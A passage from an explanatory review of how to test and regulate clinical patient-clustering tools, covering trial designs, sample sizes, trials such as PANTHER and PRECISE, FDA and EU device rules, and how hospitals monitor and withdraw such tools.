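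| Guided care, by ward or hospital | Whole wards or hospitals, to have the tool or not | The same, including any change in how staff treat everyone | Whether the clusters differ in response |

Only the stratified design has treated and untreated patients in every cluster, so only it shows directly whether the treatment's effect differs between clusters. An enriched trial cannot show this, even if it finds that the treatment works. For example, a trial that enrols only hyperinflammatory patients might find that a drug saves 5 in 100. If the drug would also save 5 in 100 other patients, the label is irrelevant, and hospitals that follow the trial will withhold an effective drug from most of their patients.

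A guided-care trial mixes the clusters' responses into one number. Let $q_j$ be cluster *j*'s share of the patients and $B_j$ the treatment's absolute benefit there. Let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be the shares of its members who receive the treatment under guided and usual care. Mortality in the guided arm is then lower by

$$\Delta=\sum_j q_j\,(g_j-u_j)\,B_j.$$

Guided care can lower mortality even when the clusters respond identically to treatment. Suppose that doctors usually give a drug to half of all patients, and that it raises mortality by 5 percentage points in every cluster. Guided care gives it only to hyperinflammatory patients, who make up 18% of the total. Mortality is then 1.6 points lower in the guided arm than under usual care, but only because fewer patients receive the drug, and the best policy would be to stop using it.

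The formula also shows why hospitals need guided-care trials. In the first two designs, research staff ensure that each patient has a label, and the protocol sets the treatment. In a guided-care trial, $g_j$ also reflects late results, wrong labels and ignored advice. LIVE was a guided-care trial, so it could reveal the harm from wrong labels.

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 is a more recent example, though its groups came from bedside signs rather than clustering. *Innovation in sepsis trials* (David, Leone and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial randomised patients with septic shock to usual care or to treatment guided by capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to skin after someone presses it. Guided patients did better on a combined measure of death, organ support and hospital stay, mainly because they spent less time on organ support. There was no meaningful difference in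 mortality. The protocol also used blood pressure and tests of heart function, so the result supports the protocol as a whole but does not show which part helped.

If a trial randomises individual patients, a doctor who learns from the tool that some patients do badly on a drug may stop giving it to similar patients in the usual-care arm. Randomising whole wards or hospitals avoids this problem. Statisticians call this design a cluster-randomised trial, but here "cluster" means the patients of one ward or hospital, not a group found by an algorithm. The design needs more patients because those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. A trial with *m* patients per hospital needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many patients as one that randomises individual patients, where $\rho$ measures that similarity. With 100 patients per hospital and a $\rho$ of 0.01, the number roughly doubles.

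### Sample sizes from the PHIND figures

In PHIND, 18% of ARDS patients were hyperinflammatory, and 51% of those died within 60 days. Suppose that a new drug might lower this to 41%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each arm is

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\,(0.51\times0.49+0.41\times0.59)}{0.10^2}\approx 386.$$

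An enriched trial would therefore randomise 772 hyperinflammatory patients, and staff would have to classify about 4,300 people to find them. PHIND recruited 525 patients with ARDS at 30 centres in 46 months. At that pace, recruiting 4,300 would take more than 30 years, although the pandemic slowed PHIND. To get an answer in about three years, a trial would need roughly 300 such centres.

A guided-care trial needs many more patients. If only the hyperinflammatory group's care changes, 82% of patients receive the same care in both arms and add only noise. The 10-point benefit in the other 18% lowers overall mortality by 1.8 points, from 32.1% to 30.3%. Detecting that difference takes about 10,400 patients per arm.

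| Design | Patients randomised | Patients or hospitals needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched | 772 | 4,300 classified |
| Stratified, testing whether the effects differ | 5,100 | 5,100 classified |
| Guided care, by patient | 20,800 | 10,400 classified, in the guided arm |
| Guided care, by hospital | 41,400 | About 414 hospitals with 100 patients each |

The stratified figure is based on the assumption that the drug does nothing for hypoinflammatory patients, 28% of whom die. The stratified trial classifies only about a fifth more patients than the enriched trial, and it tests whether the drug's effect depends on the label. But it enrols nearly seven times as many people, most of them from the group that the researchers do not expect to benefit.

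Researchers can avoid most of the waste in a guided-care trial by randomising only patients whose care the tool would change. Software classifies every patient and, for those it classifies as hyperinflammatory, randomly shows its advice to the doctor or withholds it. If doctors always followed the advice, 386 patients per arm would again be enough. If they followed it for three patients in four, the difference would fall to 7.5 points and the trial would need about 690 per arm. This design still tests the tool as doctors use it, but it provides no information about the other clusters.

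The threshold for the label also affects how many participants the trial needs. In the ARDS trial on which Sinha and colleagues tested their formula, a threshold of 0.5 would label 309 patients in 1,000 as hyperinflammatory, about 90% of them correctly. A threshold of 0.295 would label 396, about 80% correctly. If a drug helps only the correctly labelled patients, and by 10 points, its average benefit is 9 points with the first threshold and 8 with the second. The trial would therefore need 28% more participants with the lower threshold, but more patients would qualify, so staff would classify about the same number either way. The lower threshold also doubles the share of participants with a wrong label, which adds to the case for a strict threshold when a drug is risky.

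### PANTHER

*Building an international precision medicine platform trial for the acute respiratory distress* (Reddy, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind PANTHER, the first large trial to randomise patients to drugs within the two ARDS subphenotypes. PANTHER is a platform trial, which tests several treatments against a shared control group and can add or drop treatments while it runs.

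Patients must join within 48 hours of an ARDS diagnosis. Staff use the same three measurements as in PHIND to assign each patient to a subphenotype. The trial then randomises the patient, with equal chances, to simvastatin, baricitinib (an arthritis drug that dampens inflammation) or usual care. Doctors know which drug a patient receives. The main outcome is the number of days alive and free of heart or lung support in the first 28, with death scored as −1. Victoria Cornelius, the trial's statistician, said on the clinical trials podcast In the Interim... in April 2026 that a trial with mortality as its main outcome would need thousands of patients.

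HARP-2 had suggested that simvastatin helps only hyperinflammatory patients, so the team could have run an enriched trial that enrolled only those patients. Anthony Gordon, one of PANTHER's leaders, said on the podcast that he and his colleague Danny McAuley had discussed this. The team included both groups because many people wanted to see whether the difference was real, and because drug regulators would want to know what happens if doctors give the drug to the other group. The patients who advised the team also did not want it to miss an unexpected benefit.

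Every three months, statisticians analyse each drug separately in each group, once enough patients have received it. They can stop a drug in one group and continue it in the other, either because it looks promising enough for a larger trial or because it doesn't look promising. They need fairly little evidence to drop a drug, since the team does not want to continue until it has proved harm. The designers chose not to assign more patients to whichever drug is ahead, because that method can mislead when the disease changes over time, and many of the infections that cause ARDS are seasonal.

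As with HARP-2, separate analyses alone do not show that the groups respond differently. PANTHER will have the data to compare the two effects directly, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether the label should guide treatment.

The hyperinflammatory group may also be small. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025), gives a target of 1,563 patients. The designers expected about 30% to be hyperinflammatory, or 156 per arm. With PHIND's 18%, there would be only 94 per arm, far below the rough maximum of 500 per arm in each group that the leaders mentioned on the podcast. A conventional test would then have about a 28% chance of detecting the 10-point fall in mortality from the earlier example. The 48-hour limit should help, since some PHIND patients had probably left the hyperinflammatory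 group before they enrolled.

A bigger concern is that participating countries may assign the label differently. British sites use the Randox machine from PHIND. According to UCSF's *Precision Medicine Adaptive Network Platform Trial in Hypoxemic Acute Respiratory Failure*, American sites will use ELLA, which identified fewer hyperinflammatory patients in PHIND. Unless the team has recalibrated the formula, a patient classified as hyperinflammatory in Belfast could be classified as hypoinflammatory in Denver.

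Some researchers think the trial is premature. *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* calls the use of simvastatin questionable until researchers better define who might benefit, and suggests that the HARP-2 finding may have been a false positive. This is possible, since the interaction p-value was 0.14, but it is a stronger argument against treating patients by subphenotype now than against running a trial that includes both groups and can drop simvastatin early.

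PANTHER enrolled its first patient on 20 November 2025, about six months later than planned. In September 2026, the registry listed it as recruiting, with completion due in May 2029 and no results. The American part is meant to enrol 300 patients but had not opened by August 2026. Monash University's *Clinical trial to test treatments for acute respiratory distress syndrome awarded $2.3M* describes plans for up to 200 more in 14 Australian intensive care units. McAuley believes a clear benefit from simvastatin in hyperinflammatory patients might be enough to change practice, but baricitinib would need a larger trial. Neither result would show whether hospitals outside the trial can use the label well.

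### ImmunoSep and TIGRIS

ImmunoSep, which has already reported, is the most encouraging trial so far of matching sepsis drugs to the patient. Researchers grouped patients by thresholds for two biomarkers, a far simpler method than clustering. One group had more than 4,420 ng/mL of ferritin, a protein that rises sharply in extreme inflammation. The drug for this group was anakinra, which blocks an inflammatory signal. The other group had less ferritin and few HLA-DR receptors on their monocytes, a type of white blood cell. Having few of these receptors is a sign of exhausted immunity, so the drug for this group was interferon-gamma, which stimulates the immune system. The trial randomised patients in each group to the matching drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

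Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care trials, summarises the results for the 276 patients analysed:

| Outcome | Matched drug | Placebo | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure score improved by at least 1.4 points by day 9 | 35.1% | 17.9% | 17.2 points better (6.8 to 27.2) |
| Died within 28 days | 43.5% | 49.7% | 6.1 points better (5.6 worse to 17.6 better) |
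| Died within 90 days | 68.7% | 67.6% | 1.1 points worse (11.9 worse to 9.8 better) |

The improvement in organ function is good evidence that the drugs did something useful. The mortality results are unclear because confirming a difference of about 6 percentage points at 28 days would take roughly 1,000 patients per arm. Between days 28 and 90, 33 patients in the matched-drug arm died, compared with 26 on placebo, so the drugs may have delayed some deaths rather than prevented them. Five of the 106 patients on interferon-gamma also had serious bleeding, compared with none of the 122 on placebo in the same group.

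ImmunoSep was two enriched trials run side by side rather than a test of guided care. No patient received the drug meant for the other group. Anakinra might have helped the patients with exhausted immunity too, in which case the matching was unnecessary. To find out, researchers would have to randomise both drugs in both groups, but many doctors would refuse to give an immune stimulant to a patient with extreme inflammation. The trial also covered fewer than half of the patients screened, because 355 of the 672 fitted neither group.

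TIGRIS, another enriched trial, tested a filter that removes bacterial toxins from the blood. It enrolled only patients with septic shock whose toxin activity fell in a middle range, because an unplanned analysis of an earlier trial had suggested that they benefit. David and colleagues report that 39% died within 28 days with the filter and 45% without it, and that the estimated probability of benefit was 95.3%. That probability combines the new patients with those from the earlier trial. Researchers chose the range because the earlier patients in it seemed to do well, so the earlier data probably exaggerate the benefit and the new patients' results are the fairer test.

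### Trials of clusters from health records

One trial, PRECISE, does use groups that came from health records alone. This is the Emory trial whose software was tested in silent mode. It has finished enrolling about as many patients as planned, but Morrison and colleagues do not report deaths or any other patient outcomes. They note that by 2024 there had been only 26 randomised trials of AI algorithms of any kind in the United States.

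*The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial* (Bhavani, Holder and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers found the groups by applying group-based trajectory modelling to the records of 12,413 patients at four Emory hospitals. This method is related to latent class analysis and is used for measurements that change over time. Emory University (2024) describes it as unsupervised learning. In a later analysis of a finished trial, mortality in Group D was 15 percentage points lower with balanced fluids, whose salts are closer to those of blood, than with normal saline. More than a dozen trials with over 35,000 critically ill patients had found no consistent difference between the two fluids.

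PRECISE combines the enriched and guided-care designs. When a doctor orders saline for a Group D patient in whom staff suspect infection, the software randomises the patient. In one arm, an alert recommends a balanced fluid but lets the doctor keep the saline. In the other, the order goes through and the doctor never learns the patient's group. The trial therefore tests the alert as doctors would use it, and it enrols few patients whose care would be the same in either arm. But it includes nobody from Groups A to C, so even a clear success would not show that balanced fluids help Group D more than the other groups. If they helped everyone, a hospital could make them the default and would not need the algorithm.

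The trial may also be too small. The team planned for 2,002 patients, which gives a 90% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 6% to 3%. Halving mortality by changing the fluid would be a remarkable effect, and a fall to 4% would require 4,986 patients for the same chance. Two features of the trial could dilute the effect further:

- Doctors dismissed or cancelled 26.3% of the 1,378 alerts. If a similar share of patients missed out on the balanced fluid, a true benefit of 3 points would look like 2.2, and the chance of detecting it would be about 63%. The planned 3 points may already allow for some refusals.
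- In earlier data, the trial's quick rule agreed with the full eight-hour model 90% of the time on Group D. If the errors ran equally in both directions and a quarter of patients were in Group D, one in five enrolled patients would belong to another group.

A finding of no clear difference would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that the fluid doesn't matter in Group D, that the quick rule selects the wrong people, or that doctors ignored the alert too often. The team plans to report how much saline each arm received, which will help to distinguish between these explanations.

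There appear to be no published results from a trial that randomised treatment within the type 2 diabetes clusters or compared cluster-guided care with usual care. TriMaster comes closest, but it grouped patients by body mass index and kidney function.

### What to fix before the first patient

Researchers should write down at least six things before enrolment starts.

1. The version of the rule, locked as in a silent evaluation. If a fault forces a change during the trial, the team should record the date and report results for both versions.
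2. The inputs, including the machine that measures them. For PANTHER, the protocol should say how the team will make readings from the American and British machines comparable.
3. Missing and impossible values. In a guided-care trial, patients whom the software cannot classify should stay in the analysis, because a real hospital would have them too.
4. What doctors see and when they may override the advice. PRECISE doctors could keep the saline if they gave a reason. The team counts every patient in the arm to which the software assigned them, whatever fluid they received. It also planned extra training if more than 25% of the fluid use in the alert arm was still saline. PANTHER's American sites will hide the subphenotype from doctors, so that it cannot influence the rest of a patient's care.
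5. The outcomes and the main comparison. PRECISE counts deaths in hospital within 30 days, so it will miss patients who die soon after going home. A trial meant to show that clusters respond differently should name the interaction test in advance, and say whether it uses the absolute or the relative scale.
6. The stopping rules. If researchers test the data five times at the 5% level and stop at the first significant result, a useless treatment has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. PRECISE planned two early looks and would stop for benefit only if p was below 0.001. It has no rule for stopping when a benefit looks unlikely, because the team considers even a small benefit worth finding in such a common treatment.

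The written protocol also has to match the software. The PRECISE protocol first made all Group D patients with a blood culture order eligible, but the software randomised them only if a doctor ordered saline. The team corrected the protocol in July 2024, a month after the trial began. Running invented patients through the whole process can reveal such mismatches, and the team tested its alerts on 15 invented patients.

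### SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI

Medical journals expect trial protocols to follow the SPIRIT checklist and trial reports to follow the CONSORT checklist. In 2020, an international group published extensions of both for trials of AI. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items and CONSORT-AI adds 14. Under both, researchers should state the version of the algorithm, how staff obtain and select its inputs, and how they handle missing or poor-quality data. Researchers should also describe how they will examine errors, what skills users need, how the output feeds into decisions, and whether others can obtain the code.

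These items cover much of the list above, and they matter because an ordinary protocol can leave them out. Bhavani and colleagues followed the general SPIRIT checklist. PRECISE's software entered zeros for missing vital signs, which is the kind of problem the item on missing inputs is meant to reveal early.

DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers an earlier stage, when a few clinicians first use a tool on real patients. Such a study belongs between the silent evaluation and the full trial. It reports whether users understand the output, how often they follow it, what goes wrong and how the developers change the tool in response. For a cluster label, it could show whether doctors take "hyperinflammatory" as a reason to give a drug or to give up on treatment. The PRECISE team found a practical problem while building its trial. Its first type of alert also appeared when saline was part of a standard set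 of orders, so the team replaced it to avoid the risk of swamping doctors with warnings.

All three are reporting guidelines. They help readers see how a team ran its trial, but they do not require stable clusters, a test of interaction or enough patients. An enriched trial could satisfy every item in CONSORT-AI and still not show whether the benefit depended on being in the cluster.

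## When weaker evidence may be enough, and what regulators ask for

A hospital that uses clusters only to plan how many beds it will need next winter does not need a trial with thousands of patients. Requiring such a trial for every use would block harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

### The case against a trial for every use

Trials are slow. PANTHER should finish in 2029, eleven years after the HARP-2 reanalysis that suggested simvastatin might help hyperinflammatory patients. Lunde and five co-authors, who studied AI devices authorised in the United States, explain why trials of software are especially hard to run. Researchers have to build the tool into each hospital's record system, train the staff and agree on common definitions of the data. By the time they finish, the developer may have replaced the version they tested. Companies also have little reason to pay for such trials,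 because investors reward regulatory clearance and insurers cover cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes.

Hospitals already use many scores on weaker evidence, but that is a dangerous precedent for clusters, even if holding them to a higher standard seems unfair. For example, more than half of US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning score, when outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, only about one alert in eight would be for a patient who has it.

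The case also supports critics of universal trials, because researchers found these failures with a retrospective study. Hospitals could have rejected the score after a similar, inexpensive test before adoption. But if the score had passed, they still would not have known whether its alerts saved lives.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on how language shapes thinking about AI, argues that the evidence for medical software should be proportionate to the risks of what it does and where it is used. For clusters, that means asking what would happen to a patient given the wrong label.

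### Evidence graded by use

| Use | Least evidence that would justify it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a population | Clusters that are stable on refitting, and checks that they do not come from recording habits | A mistake misleads readers, but nobody's care depends on it |
| Planning staff and beds | Forecasts for later months at the same hospital that beat forecasts made without clusters | Managers need correct totals, and errors about individual patients can cancel out |
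| Selecting trial participants | A fixed rule that has passed a silent evaluation, and a good reason to expect a different response | The control group can reveal a useless or harmful treatment |
| Prompting an extra check | A prospective study in which the prompt finds cases that staff would have missed, with a count of false alarms | A wrong prompt usually costs time and a needless test |
| Changing treatment | Randomised evidence that the treatment's effect differs between clusters, then a randomised test of guided care | Hospital records confuse the drug's effect with doctors' choices, and wrong labels can cancel the gain |
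| Withholding treatment | Randomised trials large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit in that cluster | Patients lose an effective treatment, and their deaths look like the expected result |

A tool meant for one of these uses can end up serving another. A planning tool changes patients' care if a manager assigns fewer nurses to their ward because they are in a low-risk cluster. A label displayed without advice needs the same evidence as a tool that changes treatment if doctors are likely to act on it. The harm from extra checks also varies. Repeating a blood pressure reading does almost no harm, but a bone marrow examination is painful, so a prompt for one should be tested in a randomised comparison.

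The standard of evidence for changing treatment can be a little lower when doctors already choose freely between two accepted options with similar risks, such as saline and balanced fluids. A hospital might then reasonably start using patients' clusters to guide that choice after a convincing reanalysis of finished trials, provided that it measures the effect as it introduces the practice.

Withholding treatment needs the most evidence because a trial that finds no significant benefit has often just enrolled too few patients. Suppose 30% of a cluster's patients would die with or without a drug. Researchers would need about 1,040 patients per arm, all from that cluster, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-percentage-point benefit with a one-sided 5% test. Ruling out a 3-point benefit would take about 2,900 per arm. If the cluster held 18% of patients, staff would have to classify about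 32,000 people to find the 5,800 needed for both arms. Few clusters will have that much evidence, so hospitals usually should not use them to withhold treatments that work in the wider population. Doctors do not need a cluster to stop a treatment that has never been shown to help anyone.

Lunde and colleagues base evidence requirements on a device's stage of development instead of its use. They propose retrospective tests on varied patients before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and, after clearance, a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes such as death. Staged requirements make sense, but fixed sample sizes are poorly suited to clusters. A trial of 2,000 patients has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to about 24%. That would be more than enough for some enriched trials, but the guided-care trial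 sketched from the PHIND figures would need ten times as many patients. A trial after clearance also comes too late for patients whose treatment the tool has already changed.

### Staggered rollout with random timing

A hospital group that has decided to adopt a tool can still learn whether it works by randomising when each ward gets it. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts with usual care, and wards switch one at a time in a random order until all have the tool. It appeals to managers because no ward misses out and trainers can visit one ward at a time.

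The analysis has to allow for changes over time. Suppose six wards are followed for seven two-month periods, and one ward starts using the tool after each of the first six. Mortality falls steadily on every ward, from 30% in the first period to 24% in the last, for reasons unrelated to the tool. If the wards are the same size, average mortality is 28.3% without the tool and 25.7% with it. The tool appears to save nearly 3 patients in 100 even though it has no effect, because most of the data from wards using it come from later periods, when mortality is lower.

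Comparing wards within the same period removes this error. In the fourth period, for example, three wards have the tool and three do not, and mortality is 27% in both groups. The first and last periods don't allow this comparison, because no ward has the tool in the first period and all do in the last. With only six wards, one unusual ward can distort the result, so a group of hospitals is a much better setting than a single hospital.

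A staggered rollout with random timing suits prompts for extra checks and changes between accepted treatments with similar risks. It is less suitable for a treatment that might do serious harm, because every ward is due to start using it before the results are known. An independent committee should be able to halt the rollout. Like other guided-care trials, a staggered rollout cannot show whether the clusters respond differently to treatment.

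### When US rules treat a cluster tool as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The guidance in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The FDA published it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It is not binding, but it tells developers which software the agency intends to regulate. Software escapes the device rules only if it meets all four of these criteria:

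1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It uses medical information such as diagnoses, single laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without directing a specific diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

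Urgent uses fail the last criterion because the FDA considers doctors unlikely to have time for that review. The agency also notes that people rely more on automated advice when they are in a hurry. It lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. Software that assigned SENECA or ARDS labels to prompt urgent treatment would therefore almost certainly be a device too, even if it used only routine measurements.

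The PRECISE rule is a harder case. It uses one set of vital signs, which the FDA generally does not count as a pattern, although the agency does count the repeated measurements used by the original eight-hour model. The FDA says software may read a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggest several intravenous fluids without being a device. But the PRECISE alert recommends one type of fluid while a doctor is ordering another for a patient with low blood pressure and a suspected infection. The FDA would probably regard the alert as a device if a company sold it.

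The rules are looser for decisions that can wait. The law firm Covington explains in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples, which closely resembles a cluster tool, sorts patients with chronic low back pain into one recommended course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. The same software would remain under FDA oversight if it handled acute back pain from an injury.

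A tool for outpatients with atrial fibrillation might qualify on similar grounds, but its developer would have to explain in plain language how the tool reaches each recommendation. That would be difficult for clusters built on a neural network's ten summary numbers. The FDA also expects the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and a newly discovered cluster doesn't meet that standard. Software that describes populations or helps plan staffing normally falls outside device law, because the Cures Act separately excludes administrative software.

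The FDA does not generally require developers to show that their products improve patient outcomes. For software outside the device rules, it recommends that developers describe their validation studies so that doctors can judge them. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This usually does not require a prospective trial. If a device is new and has no equivalent on sale, the company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. The highest-risk devices need clinical evidence before approval.

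The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The decision support guidance that the agency reissued three weeks later still lists a document with the same title among existing policies.

### The EU rules on devices and AI

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose in individual patients, such as predicting the course of a disease. A label that shows only a patient's outlook can be a device in the EU even where the FDA would not regulate it.

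The regulation's Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in risk class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious deterioration, and to III if the decision could kill a patient or do permanent harm. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that this leaves virtually no device software in class I, where manufacturers can mostly certify themselves. A tool that steers treatment in septic shock would probably be in class IIb or III. An independent organisation, called a notified body, would have to assess it.

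Manufacturers must support their claims with a clinical evaluation, but the regulation defines clinical benefit broadly, so better diagnosis or patient management can count. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, though it does not have to be randomised. Hospitals that build a tool for their own patients can be exempt from many of the requirements, but not from the basic ones on safety and performance.

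The EU's AI Act adds duties, including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not require proof that patients do better. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026), expects most AI medical devices to count as high-risk under the Act as passed, but says proposals from late 2025 could release them from those duties.

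One of these proposals, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), would amend both the device regulation and the AI Act's list of related laws. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the changes to Rule 11 should match a program's class to its clinical risk and avoid a high class where patients are little affected. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all device software will stay in class IIa or above. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* (2025), the exemption for devices that hospitals make for their own use would also become more flexible. That could matter a great deal for clusters, since hospital researchers build many of them.

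### What the authorised devices had been tested for

Regulators seldom require trials, and Lunde and colleagues found that companies had registered them for only 34 of 1,357 devices. The team identified these trials by following links from the FDA's summary pages to a trial registry. Of the 34 devices, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication.

| Main outcome of the registered trial | Trials |
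|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure | 28 |
| Workflow, such as time saved | 3 |
| Death, serious illness, daily functioning or quality of life | 3 |

The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's breakdown lists four as retrospective. Only nine trials enrolled more than 500 people, and only three concerned treatment.

The figure of three in 1,357 probably overstates the neglect. The search would have missed trials that the FDA's pages did not link to, and the team did not compare these devices with ones that do not use AI. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and accuracy may be a sensible outcome for software that sharpens a scan or measures a tumour. It cannot be the outcome for clusters used to decide who gets a drug, because there is no correct answer to check the label against.

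*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024, in which 24% had no clinical performance study and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials. It also reports that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This does not prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, since those devices may have differed in other ways. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for coronary artery scans, concludes that clearance certifies equivalence to an earlier device, not clinical benefit.

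### Frameworks for judging clusters

Regulators do not ask whether clusters are stable or predictive, so researchers, journals and hospitals must check this themselves. Current practice is poor. *What do we mean when we say we are clustering multimorbidity?* (2025) cites a review of 111 studies that grouped people by their long-term illnesses. In 79 of these studies, researchers checked whether the clusters were associated with outcomes. They tested stability on subsamples in 26 studies and compared different methods in only seven. Groups made by dividing patients at an arbitrary level of severity can also pass the most common check, association with outcomes. *Ensemble clustering*, a tutorial on combining several clusterings, reports that there is no consensus on how to validate clusters in outside data. It suggests that teams at least publish a rule for assigning new patients to clusters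 so that others can test it.

Lisik and colleagues propose judging clusters in three domains: clinical relevance, stability and generalisability, and ease of identification. This is a useful short screen, and it rightly gives weight to how easily clinicians can assign patients to clusters at the bedside. Clinical relevance is the easiest domain to misuse, because a team could satisfy it by showing that clusters differ in mortality when the proposed use requires them to differ in response to treatment. Anyone applying the scheme should therefore state the intended use first.

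Long's more elaborate framework has five layers of validation, so a good result on one type of test cannot substitute for the others, and it considers fairness at every stage of the analysis. A ten-stage workflow covers the path to implementation. Long also introduces CREST, the Clustering Reporting and Evaluation Standard, which is meant to make clustering studies transparent enough for others to reproduce. CREST could fill a gap, because CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI apply to trials, and most clusters never reach a trial. But Long calls it an initial scaffold and published it only on 4 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet that it improves studies.

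### A readiness check on one paper

*Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* (2026) is a good test case because it reports unfavourable results. In acute compartment syndrome, pressure builds inside a muscle and cuts off its blood supply, and surgeons may have only hours to save the limb. The researchers divided patients into five clusters.

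| Check | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Do the clusters return on refitting? | Median ARI of 0.766 over 30 subsamples of 80% | Fairly good |
| Do the data favour five clusters? | Median ARI of 0.724 for four and 0.793 for six; silhouette score of 0.070 | No, the choice was practical |
| Do other methods find them? | ARI of 0.003 with hierarchical clustering and 0.293 with k-medoids, a relative of k-means | No |
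| Do they depend on care already given? | ARI of 0.203 without early transfusion, steroids and fluids | Yes, heavily |
| Can staff assign patients in time? | The label depends partly on early treatments, which may still be under way when surgeons must decide | Doubtful without a silent evaluation |
| Do the clusters respond differently to treatment? | No randomised comparison by cluster appears to exist | Unknown |
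| Does using them help patients? | No guided-care trial appears to exist | Unknown |

Removing the treatments changed the groups much more than resampling did (an ARI of 0.203, compared with 0.766 from ordinary refitting). Part of that change may reflect lost information about the patients' condition, because a transfusion also indicates how much blood a patient has lost. But a label that depends on the first treatments is still a poor guide to choosing them.

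These clusters can be used to describe the patients in the study, but not for any use further down the list. The researchers largely agree, calling them "exploratory clinical patterns". The title mentions external validation, but the rule would still depend on early care if it were applied in another hospital.

Better stability would not be enough to show that clusters should guide care. Karaçam, Kültürsay and colleagues (2025), in *From patterns to prognosis*, divided 524 patients with advanced heart failure into two clusters that hardly changed on resampling. Patients in the worse cluster were 3.84 times as likely, at any given time, to die, receive a heart pump or have a transplant. But some of that gap reflects doctors' decisions, because doctors choose patients for pumps and transplants partly from exercise tests and heart pressures, and the algorithm used measurements of the same kind.

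When Karaçam and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the patients, the pooled hazard ratio was 0.83, in the opposite direction from the original result. They present this as a measure of reproducibility, but more likely the numbers assigned to the clusters swapped between runs, which would make the pooled figure meaningless. Either way, it does not support their suggestion that patients in the worse cluster may benefit from earlier advanced treatment.

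### Monitoring and withdrawal

A hospital that adopts a cluster tool should decide in advance what it will measure, who will look at the results and what would make it stop using the tool. Lunde and colleagues recommend strict version control, checks for drift and bias, and predefined conditions that trigger a new validation. They also suggest that hospitals keep a list of approved AI tools, as they do for drugs.

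Limits for each cluster's size are easy to calculate. If a hospital classifies *n* patients a month and expects a share *q* in one cluster, chance alone makes the observed share vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

With 500 patients and an expected share of 18%, the standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points. Staff should investigate a result more than three standard deviations away, which means below 13% or above 23%. With 100 patients a month, the limits widen to about 6% and 30%, so a small unit should combine several months of data. Staff should also track the average of each input, the share of patients the software cannot classify, and how often doctors reject the advice. They should break down each figure by language, insurance and distance from the hospital, because a steady average can hide a failure in one group.

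Outcomes are harder to monitor because the tool changes the outcomes it predicts. The most reliable solution is to keep a small randomised comparison running. The software could withhold its advice for a random 10% of eligible patients, who would receive usual care. This needs about 2.8 times as many patients as an even split for the same precision, but it continues to show whether the advice helps. The comparison needs ethical approval and is defensible only while there is real doubt about the benefit.

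The hospital should switch the tool off after problems such as a new assay, a change in coding, a software fault or an unexplained shift in cluster size, until staff have fixed and retested it. It should withdraw the tool for good if a sound trial finds that guided care does harm or that the clusters do not differ in treatment response in ways that matter to the decision, or if a simpler score works as well. A change in standard treatment can also be enough reason to withdraw it, because a trial against the old treatment may provide little evidence about the new one.

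After a hospital withdraws the tool, doctors who have learned to think of a patient as hyperinflammatory may keep treating the patient according to that label. The hospital should also tell doctors why it withdrew the tool, remove the label from order sets and local protocols, and review patients who are still on a treatment, or still going without one, because of the label.
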